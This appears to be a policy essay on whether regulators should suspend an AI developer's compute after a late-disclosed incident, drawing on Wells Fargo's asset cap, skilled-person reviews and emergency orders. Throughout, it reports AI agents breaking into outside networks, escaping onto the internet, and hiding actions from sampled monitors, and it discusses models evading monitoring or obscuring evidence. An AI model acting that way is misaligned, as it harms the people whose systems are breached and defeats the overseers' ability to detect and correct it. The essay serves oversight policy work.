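Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, opened millions of unrequested accounts to meet sales quotas. According to House Financial Services Committee Republicans, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016, and in September 2016 it faced $185 million in penalties and settlements with two federal agencies and the Los Angeles city attorney. It had also illegally repossessed service members' cars and charged drivers for insurance they did not need.

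On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo, whose parent company it supervises, not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. Schroeder and Anand (2025), in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*, put the limit at $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed explained in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks, so a limit on growth fit the problem. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans.

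The Fed also told the former chairman, John Stumpf, that he had continued to support the sales goals that caused much of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). The bank agreed to replace four directors, and the Fed made every current director sign the order.

By consenting, Wells Fargo gave up its rights to a hearing and to challenge the order in court. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied the limit to the bank's average assets over two consecutive quarters, so the bank could exceed it briefly, for instance after an unusually large deposit, if it shrank again soon afterwards.

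To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo first had to submit plans within 60 days for stronger board oversight and better risk management. After the Fed accepted the plans and the bank carried them out, outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to review the results. A second outside review, after the changes had become routine, would test whether they worked and would last, but lifting the cap did not depend on it. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by ending a suspension once a repair passes its first test, while keeping the rest of the order in force until the repair passes a later one.

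### Why the cap lasted seven years

Wells Fargo expected the cap to end much sooner. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reports that the bank itself had asked for the order's deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first outside review. But in May 2018 the Fed rejected the bank's first plans as too incomplete to evaluate. In March 2019 it rejected a second version, which still had large gaps, basic errors and "illogical timeframes". Fed staff had been meeting the bank's managers weekly to explain what they wanted.

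The investigators partly blamed the bank's hurry to escape the cap. Wells Fargo's internal audit team had warned that the timetable was too short to check whether the changes worked. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, asked the Fed for an extension so that the bank could prepare a "robust response". He gave the bank's directors different reasons in an email, including that a new chief risk officer could then review the plans before the bank submitted them, which would make her less likely to recommend fundamental changes.

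The committee's Republicans rejected the Democrats' view that Wells Fargo was too big to manage, but they agreed that its plans were often late or incomplete. They said the bank was no closer to complying when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016.

The poor plans account for only about the first two years. The bank then had to rebuild its risk controls across a company with more than 200,000 employees and show that they worked. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after studying the outside reviews and making its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited focused managers, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Democrats in Congress objected to the decision and asked for the evidence behind it. Their letter listed more recent sanctions against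 the bank, including a $35 million fine from the securities regulator (House Financial Services Committee Democrats). The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after what the Federal Reserve (2026) called nearly a decade of work.

A company under a costly restriction has a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to claim too early that it has done so. Release conditions that a company can meet by writing a plan encourage premature claims. A test in which auditors stage an escape is harder to pass with paperwork alone. The Fed wanted better management across an entire bank, which was reasonable after such widespread misconduct, but a similarly broad demand for a better "safety culture" at an AI developer could also take years to satisfy.

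### A cap on a developer's computing

A matching order for an AI developer would limit the computing it uses for training and internal work to the amount it used in the quarter before the incident. For 100,000 processors running constantly, that is about 218 million processor-hours a quarter. Computing for customer services and auditor-approved safety work would not count towards the limit. The Fed made a similar exception in April 2020, when it let Wells Fargo exceed its cap to make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses.

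The Fed's two-quarter average would not work well for AI. A developer that used only 60% of its allowance in one quarter could use 140% in the next, perhaps for the largest training run in its history. The order would therefore need a separate limit on the size of any single run. Counting mathematical operations would be better than counting processor-hours, since newer processors do more in an hour. Even so, a developer could build more capable models within the cap by improving its methods.

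A cap would also hurt an AI developer much sooner than it hurt Wells Fargo. While Wells Fargo stayed the same size, its rival JPMorgan Chase grew by about three-quarters, from roughly $2.5 trillion in assets to $4.4 trillion. If an AI developer's competitors tripled their computing every year, which is a reasonable assumption, a capped developer would fall equally far behind in about six months. A seven-year cap would probably end its time as a leading developer. A compute cap therefore needs a review every month or two, and a regulator shouldn't assume that a cap is always milder than a halt. Stopping all work for three weeks might hurt the developer less than capping it for a year.

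Like the limit on Boeing's production, a compute cap makes sense only once the company has contained the incident.

### Skilled-person reviews in the United Kingdom

Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act* (2000) lets British financial regulators require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant, whether or not the firm agrees. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators with this power, sets the scope of every review it commissions.

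| | The firm hires the reviewer | The FCA hires the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The firm, with the FCA's approval, or the FCA | The FCA |
| Who pays | The firm | The firm |
| Who receives the report | The FCA, through the firm, which can normally comment first | The FCA directly |
| Reviews in 2025/26 | 26 | 5 |

The 31 reviews in the table come from the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. Twelve of them concerned financial crime, and 11 firms carried out all 31. Nineteen reviews finished during the year and cost £47.6 million in total, an average of about £2.5 million each. The FCA commissioned eight more between April and June 2026 and hired none of those reviewers itself, according to its *Skilled person reviews* page.

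At $1.33 to the pound, the average review costs about $3.3 million, less than the $4.8 million cost of idling 100,000 processors for one day at $2 an hour each. An AI review could cost several times as much as a financial one and still be cheap compared with a halt.

The firm and anyone who has provided it with services connected to the matter must give the reviewer all reasonable help. The regulator can ask a court to enforce this duty. A similar rule for AI would cover contractors such as Irregular, whose records might show what happened in a test even if the developer had kept none.

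The power to appoint skilled persons is less useful for finding out who hid something. The FCA's guidance, *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, recommends using other powers, such as appointing formal investigators, to gather evidence of past misconduct. It reserves skilled persons mainly for expert analysis and recommendations. An AI regulator could similarly have its own investigators question managers about a concealed incident and have outside specialists test the repair.

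The FCA can combine a skilled-person review, which does not itself restrict a firm's activities, with an order that does. In 2020 it required the online bank Monzo to have its defences against financial crime independently reviewed, and barred it from accepting new high-risk customers in the meantime. Monzo signed up more than 34,000 of them before the restriction ended in 2022, and in 2025 the FCA fined it £21 million. The restriction relied on Monzo's own weak controls to identify high-risk customers. A narrow suspension order would have the same flaw if it relied on the AI developer's own software to identify prohibited training jobs.

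British regulators may also be able to order such a review of an AI developer without a new AI law. The FCA's *CTPS 13.4 Appointment and reporting process* (2025) sets out a similar procedure for "critical third parties", which are suppliers, such as cloud companies, that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. If British banks depended heavily on one developer's models, the Treasury could perhaps designate that developer. But the review would have to concern the developer's services to the financial sector, so it would be a poor way to examine an internal research model.

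### The Independent Foreclosure Review

American regulators tried outside reviews on a much larger scale after the 2008 financial crisis, but most of the reviews were never finished. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, had been repossessing homes using documents their staff signed without checking. In April 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to search their loan files for errors, as Evans (2013) told a Senate subcommittee in *Foreclosure Review*. The servicers chose and paid the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval.

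More than four million borrowers were eligible for a review, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies' work for Congress. The GAO found that the reviews were complicated, that the regulators' guidance was too broad, and that the regulators did little to check whether consultants applied the same standards. Two borrowers with the same complaint could therefore get different answers. Some consultants had as many as 16,000 test questions, according to Mondaq's *GAO releases report on independent foreclosure review*, and the regulators kept extending the deadline for borrowers to ask for a review.

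In January 2013 the regulators began replacing the reviews with payments, and only one servicer's review continued. The other servicers had to provide $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms, according to the GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). The cash averages about $886 per borrower. The reviews were meant to find the borrowers whom servicers had harmed, but borrowers received the cash whether or not anyone had established harm. By then the consultants had earned nearly $2 billion.

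The consultants' dependence on the servicers drew a lot of criticism, and because their fees grew with the work, they had little reason to finish quickly. But the defects the GAO identified would have hampered fully independent reviewers too, because the regulators had sent several firms to look for every kind of error in a huge number of files without setting consistent criteria for identifying one.

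An AI regulator could repeat this mistake by asking auditors to find everything wrong with a developer's agents. The foreclosure reviews collapsed after 21 months, and a cluster left idle that long would be largely out of date when it restarted. The auditors need a short list of questions before they start, and a fixed fee would remove their incentive to prolong the work. If the regulator halted two developers, their auditors should run the same tests, so that neither company could restart merely because its auditor was more lenient.

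### Promontory's altered reports

Promontory Financial Group, a consultancy that earned more than $900 million from the foreclosure reviews, was also the subject of a dispute over altered findings. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had hired it to examine transactions that may have broken US sanctions on Iran and other countries. Promontory's reports went to regulators, including New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive AI incident reports under the RAISE Act.

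In August 2015 the department concluded that Promontory had softened or removed wording at the request of the bank or its lawyers and had not shown independent judgement. Promontory disputed this. The department then moved to deny Promontory access to confidential information about the banks the department supervises, which a consultancy needs for most regulatory work in New York. About two weeks later, Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and to forgo some new work in the state for six months. It accepted that in certain cases its conduct had not met the department's current requirements.

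Promontory continued to advise banks in trouble after the case. The House Financial Services Committee found that Wells Fargo hired the firm in January 2017 to help set up an office required after the accounts scandal. In an email, a manager at the bank welcomed Promontory's expertise because "we are really figuring this out as we go".

An auditor can mislead a regulator just by removing a sentence from a draft, and nobody who reads only the final version will know. The FCA more commonly lets a firm comment on a report before the FCA receives it, but that seems like too much trust to place in a developer that has already concealed an incident. In that case, the auditor should send every draft to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and the developer should comment in writing. The developer could still correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, but the regulator would see each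 change it requested.

Even an honest reviewer can be given incomplete evidence. Wells Fargo withheld documents from the consultant evaluating its sales practices, and until 2017 its policy allowed it to misuse legal privilege to hide documents from regulators. Lawyers are often closely involved in AI developers' incident investigations, so auditors should expect similar arguments over which records they can see.

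### Temporary cease-and-desist orders

Negotiating a growth cap or appointing a reviewer takes time. When a danger cannot wait, US bank regulators can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(c). The regulator must have served formal charges of a legal violation or an unsafe practice. It must also determine that, before the case is over, the conduct is likely to do at least one of the following:

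- make the bank insolvent or cost it a significant part of its assets or earnings;
- weaken the bank's condition;
- harm depositors' interests in some other way.

The temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. It can make the bank stop the practice, repair the damage or limit its growth. The bank has 10 days to ask a federal district court to suspend, narrow or cancel the order, though the judge has no deadline for ruling. By contrast, a developer under the FRONTIER Act could usually go to court only after the Secretary of Commerce had issued a final order. A hearing on the charges against a bank normally begins 30 to 60 days after the regulator serves them, and the temporary order can stay in force until the case ends.

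The threshold is also easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's, because a regulator can act to prevent significant harm to one bank without foreseeing a disaster. An AI law that took this approach could allow a temporary order when a developer's agents were likely to break into more outside systems before the hearing ended.

Another part of the statute fits undisclosed incidents even better. If a bank's records are so incomplete or inaccurate that the regulator cannot determine its financial condition, the regulator can order the bank to stop the practice that caused this or to correct the records. The regulator does not have to show that the bank is close to failure. The order lasts until the case is over or the regulator finds that the records are accurate.

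Congress could write a similar rule for developers. If a company could not show from its logs what its agents had done, the government could stop those agents until an auditor confirmed that the logs were reliable. A developer could avoid such an order by keeping good logs. The rule would fill most of the gap that the two House bills leave over concealment, without requiring proof of what managers had intended.

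Such orders put heavy pressure on their targets. In March 1992 a federal regulator accused the law firm Kaye Scholer of helping a failed savings institution keep information from its examiners. The regulator demanded $275 million and used a temporary order to restrict what the firm and its partners could do with their assets. Kaye Scholer denied wrongdoing but settled for $41 million within a week, before a judge had ruled on the accusations. A right to go to court within 10 days does little to protect a company that cannot wait for the result. An AI developer falling further behind its competitors every day might also accept unreasonable terms, so the law would have to limit what a temporary order could demand.

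### What bank examiners can already see

These orders are easier to use against banks because regulators already have so much information about the industry. Examiners work full-time at the largest American banks, and the banks file detailed accounts every quarter in a standard form. The Fed could define the Wells Fargo cap by citing two lines of an existing report. A regulator that wanted to cap OpenAI's computing would have to invent a measure, ask the company for the starting figure and find a way to check it.

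Banks also need a charter and deposit insurance, which gives them a strong reason to stay on good terms with their supervisors. This helps explain why Wells Fargo consented to the cap and waived its right to a hearing. An AI developer that doesn't need a licence would be more likely to contest a similar restriction.

Examiners inside Wells Fargo did not stop the sales abuses promptly. The Los Angeles Times described sales pressure and unwanted accounts in December 2013, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had staff at the bank by early 2014. House Financial Services Committee Republicans found that the bureau did not begin a review until May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued. Democratic investigators complained that another regulator had known of risky sales practices since 2009, and that the Fed had sent the bank private letters about its weak controls for years.

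Resident inspectors at AI developers could similarly collect warnings for years without acting on them. They would still make a cap or a temporary order much easier to carry out, because they could identify the relevant machines and begin checking them the same day. A legislature could also start with a cheaper measure, such as requiring each large developer to report every quarter how much computing went to training, internal use and customer services. If this reporting began before the next serious incident, a regulator would at least have a starting figure that the developer had supplied before learning that a cap was coming.

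## Whether a regulator should suspend first and audit second

A bank can usually stay open while outsiders examine it. Stopping an AI developer's work before an audit is harder to justify, because the halt does its damage before anyone has established the facts. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A developer that disclosed an incident late has made its other assurances less credible.
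2. The danger may continue while the developer trains its models or uses them internally.
3. An outside audit can settle the matter in a tolerable time.
4. The halt is reversible and its cost has a limit.
5. No milder measure would do.

If all five hold, the regulator should suspend first and audit second. The fifth is the hardest to satisfy.

### Trust after a late report

A late report can be a sign of diligence. Anthropic disclosed its January breach in September because it had gone back through its records, and a company that never checked would have had nothing to disclose. A regulator that distrusts the developer with the most late reports might be distrusting the one that reviewed its records most thoroughly.

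This objection answers doubts about the company's honesty, but the regulator also needs to know whether the company can see what its agents are doing. Even an innocent late report is evidence that it could not. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. If monitors check a random fifth of samples and always detect trouble in the ones they check, they will miss a one-off event 80% of the time, but they will miss all ten occurrences of a repeated one only about 11% of the time. A developer with that coverage could therefore be sincere but mistaken in promising that a rare behaviour had stopped.

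In October 2023, California suspended the driverless-taxi permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after losing trust in the company. One of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian, and the state said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. It was hard to tell an omission from a technical fault, but either way officials had not learned the most important fact about the accident from the company.

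Lost trust matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check. If a developer says it has switched off a cluster, an inspector can read the power meter. If it says a new model has not acquired an older model's bad behavior, the regulator has to take its word or have someone test the model. Lost trust is therefore a reason to audit after almost any late disclosure, but a reason to suspend only when public safety depends on a claim that nobody has yet been able to check.

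### Danger after the incident is over

By the time a regulator hears about an incident that a developer disclosed late, the agents involved have usually stopped. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a related criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about the speed, because officials cannot switch off an attacker that nobody has identified. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the attack on its servers without knowing whose agents were responsible.

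A suspension is meant to prevent the next incident. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI's agents went on attacking the company's own network for several days, and in September another research model got onto the internet. In either case, a regulator would have been unwise to assume that the danger had passed.

Still, "may continue" is an easy standard to meet, since any model might misbehave. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a federal judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous systems, the judge objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it stopped all of a company's training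 because one agent had escaped. The regulator should be able to name something the halted work shares with the incident, such as the model, the kind of training environment or the faulty monitoring.

Some supporters of the Kill Switch Act worry that a company might be unable to stop its own system. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that no law guarantees that it can. Perez offers some evidence for the concern. He had two language models from competing companies classify about 1,400 publicly reported AI incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents where AI was central to the harm, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agents and physically harmful systems mostly lacked a technical way to stop them, while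 other systems mostly lacked anyone with the authority to do so.

This is weak evidence about research clusters, because the incidents came from AI systems already in use, and the two models' initial judgments of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of cases. But it suggests that a legal power to halt agents would achieve little unless developers had already built the means to do it, which the bill would require.

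### What an audit has to settle

The third premise is doubtful if the auditors have to explain everything. A complicated breach could take two to four months to audit, and there is no accepted standard for deciding whether a company's agents are safe. AI systems may also produce much of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that future systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while being capable of deception. It responds by requiring very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can obscure the evidence.

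Aviation suggests a more modest goal, which is to limit the harm from another failure even if its cause is still unknown. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and let each plane fly again once its operator had made an approved modification to the battery system. Perez notes that neither this grounding nor the 737 MAX's depended on the accident investigators finishing. The 787 was carrying passengers again within about four months, more than a year before American investigators published their final report on the first battery fire. Boeing had put the battery in a steel enclosure that vented smoke out of the plane, so a fire would do little damage whatever had started it.

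After an AI agent misbehaves, a regulator could have its cluster cut off from the internet, have the barrier tested with simulated escape attempts, and then let work resume while auditors continue to study why the agent misbehaved. Work might then resume in weeks rather than months.

It works less well if a model has learned to evade its monitors, because the staged escapes are partly a test of those monitors. The Straits Times reported in October that METR and Redwood had found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Checking that one such flaw has been fixed is a small job compared with a full investigation, so it need not delay a restart by much.

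The regulator can also save time by preparing before an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies could call on outside experts who have already been vetted, and should rehearse emergencies with officials. Those experts would help fix the model, so a regulator would need a separate group to judge the fix.

### The cost of being wrong

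Idling 100,000 processors for 45 days would cost an estimated $216 million, but the developer could lose more, because the effects of a halt can outlast it. When the judge blocked the drilling moratorium, the Interior Department issued a second one to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to sources that Perez cites. The spill itself may explain part of this. After its suspension, Cruise never got its driverless taxis back into regular service, and General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024.

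Many critics of a shutdown power fear that the United States would lose ground to China. Thierer points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems. *Reason* compares AI with commercial drones, where years of American approvals and paperwork helped China dominate the market. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had expected the two countries to tie in AI. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, he said it had not occurred to him that the administration "could trip the U.S. efforts from behind", Japan Today reported.

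This is a serious objection to a long or industry-wide halt. It is weaker against a 45-day halt at one company, since its American competitors would keep training. OpenAI itself judged that it could tolerate two pauses in 2026. A developer that has lost control of its network may also be easier to steal from, and a foreign rival could gain more from a copy of the model weights than from a few weeks' head start. But the objection gets stronger each time a regulator renews an order, and Wells Fargo's growth cap lasted years longer than the bank had expected.

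Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that it would speed up American AI. In the press release from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects customers to trust developers that can shut down their agents. That is a good reason to require developers to have shutdown controls, but it is less clear that a company would move faster because an official could also use them.

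The case for suspending first is much better for a halt of a few days than for one of 45 days, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the disaster to prevent would cause $1 billion in damage, the property-damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act. In money alone, a 45-day halt costing $216 million would be worthwhile if it had at least a 21.6% chance of preventing the disaster. A three-day halt would cost $14.4 million and need only a 1.44% chance. Possible deaths would lower both percentages, and revenue lost through a delayed product would raise them. Few late-disclosed incidents would give a regulator grounds to expect a one-in-five chance of disaster, but a one-in-70 chance is much easier to believe when nobody knows what the agents are doing.

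Whether a halt is reversible depends partly on how the regulator carries it out. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. This cut off the air supply to the brakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. A regulator that switched off a research cluster without checking what it was running could similarly disable monitoring used to restrain AI agents elsewhere.

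### Whether something milder would do

The mildest option is to ask the company for more testing or safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said after the June directive that a functioning administration would simply have asked Anthropic for these. A request should usually come first if the company is cooperative and the danger is not immediate. It may fail if the company disputes the risk, and it is a poor response to a company that has just been caught hiding something.

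| Measure | What keeps running | Idle computing over 45 days | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit without a halt | Everything | None | The company reported honestly and the danger seems to have passed |
| Narrow halt | Everything except the model, tools or training environments involved | $21.6 million for a tenth of the cluster | The cause is known and the company's records are reliable |
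| Compute cap | All existing work | None | The company has contained the incident but its controls have not kept up with its growth |
| Resident monitor | Everything, until the monitor objects | None | The company has restarted, or keeps having similar incidents |
| Full halt | Only security work and other exempt jobs | Up to $216 million | Nobody can say which work is dangerous |

A regulator could discourage stalling without suspending compute at the start of an audit. It could set a deadline for the company to give auditors the logs and checkpoints they need, and suspend compute automatically if the company misses it. The threat would create much of the same pressure as an immediate suspension, and a company that cooperated would lose no training time.

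A narrow halt is the best choice when the developer can reliably identify the dangerous jobs. A compute cap would probably not have prevented any of the 2026 incidents, because the agents were running on computers the companies already had. A cap is useful later, when the regulator is deciding whether a developer is ready for a larger training run.

A resident monitor would be an outsider inside the company who sees its alerts and can stop a job. Constantin reported OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring system, when run on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. That would have given someone with authority plenty of time to act, but the system's designers already knew what had happened. A monitor also has to understand an alert and be willing to act on it, and bank examiners stationed at Wells Fargo were slow to do so. A monitor who could stop a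 job for a few hours without asking permission would be more useful than one who could only write to headquarters.

Thierer warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. Audits and monitors could have this effect as easily as halts. Developers competed a little in September over access for outside evaluators, but OpenAI then gave its assessors much less access than Sam Altman had promised. A legal minimum might discourage some voluntary efforts, but those of 2026 were modest enough that the public would not lose much.

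The fifth premise therefore holds when nobody can tell which work is dangerous, or when the regulator has good reason to distrust the records that would show it. Even then, a full halt is necessary only until investigators have secured the evidence and separated the dangerous jobs from the rest. After that, a narrow halt is usually enough. Lieu's office similarly describes the Kill Switch Act as a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown.

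### Misuse of the power, and calls for a longer halt

A government that can suspend developers for safety reasons can also use that power against one it dislikes. Thierer calls a mandated kill switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises free-speech concerns. The speech objection is weaker against a halt on training, because training publishes nothing. But the June directive applied to a company already in conflict with the administration. The investor Martin Varsavsky said that any startup making frontier models was now at the government's mercy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the Kill Switch Act, said officials should not make such decisions "impulsively" or subject them to "political favoritism".

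Perez proposes that every stop order give its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. Each order would also specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. Affected companies would get a prompt review. He found nothing this complete in the forty AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed. Only seven contained any binding requirement to stop, and none fully explained when work could resume.

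These conditions would have helped Anthropic in June, but they would not stop officials from investigating opponents more eagerly than friends. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, the official who sent the June letter. An early hearing before a judge is therefore a better safeguard than additional criteria.

Others think a halt tied to one audit is too short. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt OpenAI's model development, arguing that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to suspend further AI development. Connor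 Leahy of ControlAI supports the Kill Switch Act but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction.

The best argument for suspension is that each audit leads to the repair of one weakness while more capable agents go on finding new ones. OpenAI's September incident, which came soon after the August repairs, fits that pattern. But suspending one developer is a poor way to slow the whole field, because its competitors carry on. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies addressed this problem more directly by signing a statement that called for an international capacity to pace development. If a second incident at one company has the same cause as the first, a regulator can take the more limited step of requiring the auditors to examine the whole monitoring system before the next restart.

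### The price of honesty

A power to halt can also affect which incidents developers disclose. Suppose that disclosing an incident brings the 45-day halt, at a cost of $216 million, and that a developer has a 30% chance of getting caught if it conceals the incident. Concealment then costs less on average unless getting caught costs at least $720 million, because 30% of $720 million is $216 million.

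If the regulator also halts the developer it catches, the halt supplies $216 million of that total and the fine has to supply the other $504 million. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on making AI agents report honestly, gives a general version of this condition. If the cost of preparing a true report and a false one is the same, lying stops paying when

p(V + L) ≥ V

where p is the chance of detection, V is what the liar gains by succeeding and L is the loss if caught. Here V is the $216 million halt that the developer avoids, and L comes to $504 million.

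The proposed fines are far smaller. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, hiding an incident for 90 days would cost $90 million. A developer that disclosed would lose $216 million from the halt, while one caught hiding the incident would lose $306 million from the halt and the fine. Disclosure would therefore be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were at least about 71% ($216 million ÷ $306 million). A law that halted every developer that reported an incident would give most of them a reason not to report.

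The result changes if only concealed incidents bring a halt:

| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident brings a 45-day halt; no fine | $216 million | $64.8 million | Conceal |
| Every incident brings a 45-day halt; $90 million fine for concealment | $216 million | $91.8 million | Conceal |
| Only concealed incidents bring a 45-day halt; no fine | $0 | $64.8 million | Disclose |
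| Only concealed incidents bring a 45-day halt; $90 million fine | $0 | $91.8 million | Disclose |
| 11-day halt if disclosed, 45-day halt if concealed; no fine | $52.8 million | $64.8 million | Disclose |

The regulator can still halt an honest developer if the halt is short. The break-even point is 13.5 days (30% of 45) without a fine and about 19 days with the $90 million fine.

Better detection also reduces the fine the regulator needs. If the chance of getting caught doubled to 60%, the fine needed on top of the halt would fall from $504 million to $144 million. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends a central office that investigates tips and offers whistleblowers payment or protection. Such an office would probably be cheaper than half-billion-dollar fines and easier to get through a legislature.

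Nobody knows the real detection rate, so the 30% is only an illustration. The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer.

Legal liability is the most obvious omission. Disclosure gives victims and prosecutors evidence to use in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigators' findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Suppose lawsuits and bad publicity cost a developer $100 million whenever an incident becomes known. Even if only concealed incidents bring a halt, disclosure now costs $100 million for certain, while concealment has an expected cost of $94.8 million (30% of $316 million), making it slightly cheaper again. Adding the $90 million fine raises the expected cost of concealment to $121.8 million, so disclosure is again the cheaper choice.

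Concern for its reputation can lead a company to disclose a breach or to hide it. Customers may leave a company that admits a breach, but they may be much angrier with one that lied about it. Companies also worry about what officials will do with a report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that fear of leaks and enforcement discouraged companies from sharing test results with governments.

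An AI developer also lacks a protection that banks have in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models banks that report suspected money laundering. In that model, investigations follow from many banks' combined signals, so a bank doesn't bring an investigation on itself just by reporting honestly. A developer that reports its own agent may bring a halt on itself, which is a good reason to base the halt on the danger rather than on the report.

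The model's most important omission is the incentive not to look for incidents, because it assumes the developer already knows about the incident. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to disclose or conceal, so a rule that halts only developers that conceal incidents would never halt it. It would also save the cost of searching, which for OpenAI has been over $500,000 a day. The rule therefore works only if developers must also monitor agents and keep logs, and if regulators treat missing logs much like a concealed incident. Protecting staff who report their own mistakes would also help, as it has in aviation.

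### Three hypothetical cases

In the first case, a developer reviews its old logs and finds that one of its test agents entered a university's network four months earlier and read some staff emails. It tells the university and the regulator within two days and hands over the logs. It has retired the model, but a successor trained in the same environments is now in internal use.

The late discovery casts doubt on the company's monitoring but not on its honesty. The successor model may pose the same danger, and the company's records are good enough to show where it is running. An audit without a full suspension should be enough if the successor is also barred from using network tools until it passes a staged test. A full suspension would discourage other developers from checking their old logs. The ban on network tools would cost about $3.4 million if it idled a tenth of a 100,000-processor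 cluster for a week.

In the second case, an agent reads a few unimportant files on a small company's server. A manager at the developer finds out, tells staff to delete the logs and orders them not to discuss it. An employee tips off the regulator three months later.

The only evidence that the breach was minor comes from people who destroyed the records, so the regulator could reasonably stop the whole cluster for five days, at a cost of $24 million, to secure the remaining evidence and interview staff. It could then keep the halt only for agents whose activity nobody could reconstruct. The developer would object that a $216 million halt over a few worthless files was absurd, and it would have a point if the purpose were to punish the breach. The purpose is to find out what happened, so if the auditors confirmed that the breach was minor and found no others, the halt should end, even though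 the manager had lied.

The punishment should come from fines and personal penalties for the manager. With a 30% chance of detection, a five-day halt and a $90 million fine give concealment an expected cost of $34.2 million. Disclosure would still have been cheaper if it led to a halt of about seven days or less.

In the third case, agents gain administrator access to a developer's main research cluster. The developer notices within hours, calls the regulator the same day, and admits that it does not know whether it has removed the agents.

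The first premise does not hold here, because the company has been fully open. A halt is still more clearly justified than in either of the other cases, because the danger is present, nobody can say which jobs are safe, and a narrow order would depend on systems that the agents may control. So a suspension power limited to concealed incidents would not cover the emergency where it is most needed.

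Suspending first revives the incentive problem, since a company that discloses an incident faces a long halt. But the company would probably have stopped most of the work anyway. If repairs would have kept the cluster idle for 30 days without an order, a 45-day suspension adds only 15 days, or $72 million. That is less than the $91.8 million expected cost of concealment with a $90 million fine, but more than the $64.8 million expected cost without one. The regulator can lower the cost of disclosure by sending auditors the same day and letting each job resume as soon as it passes.
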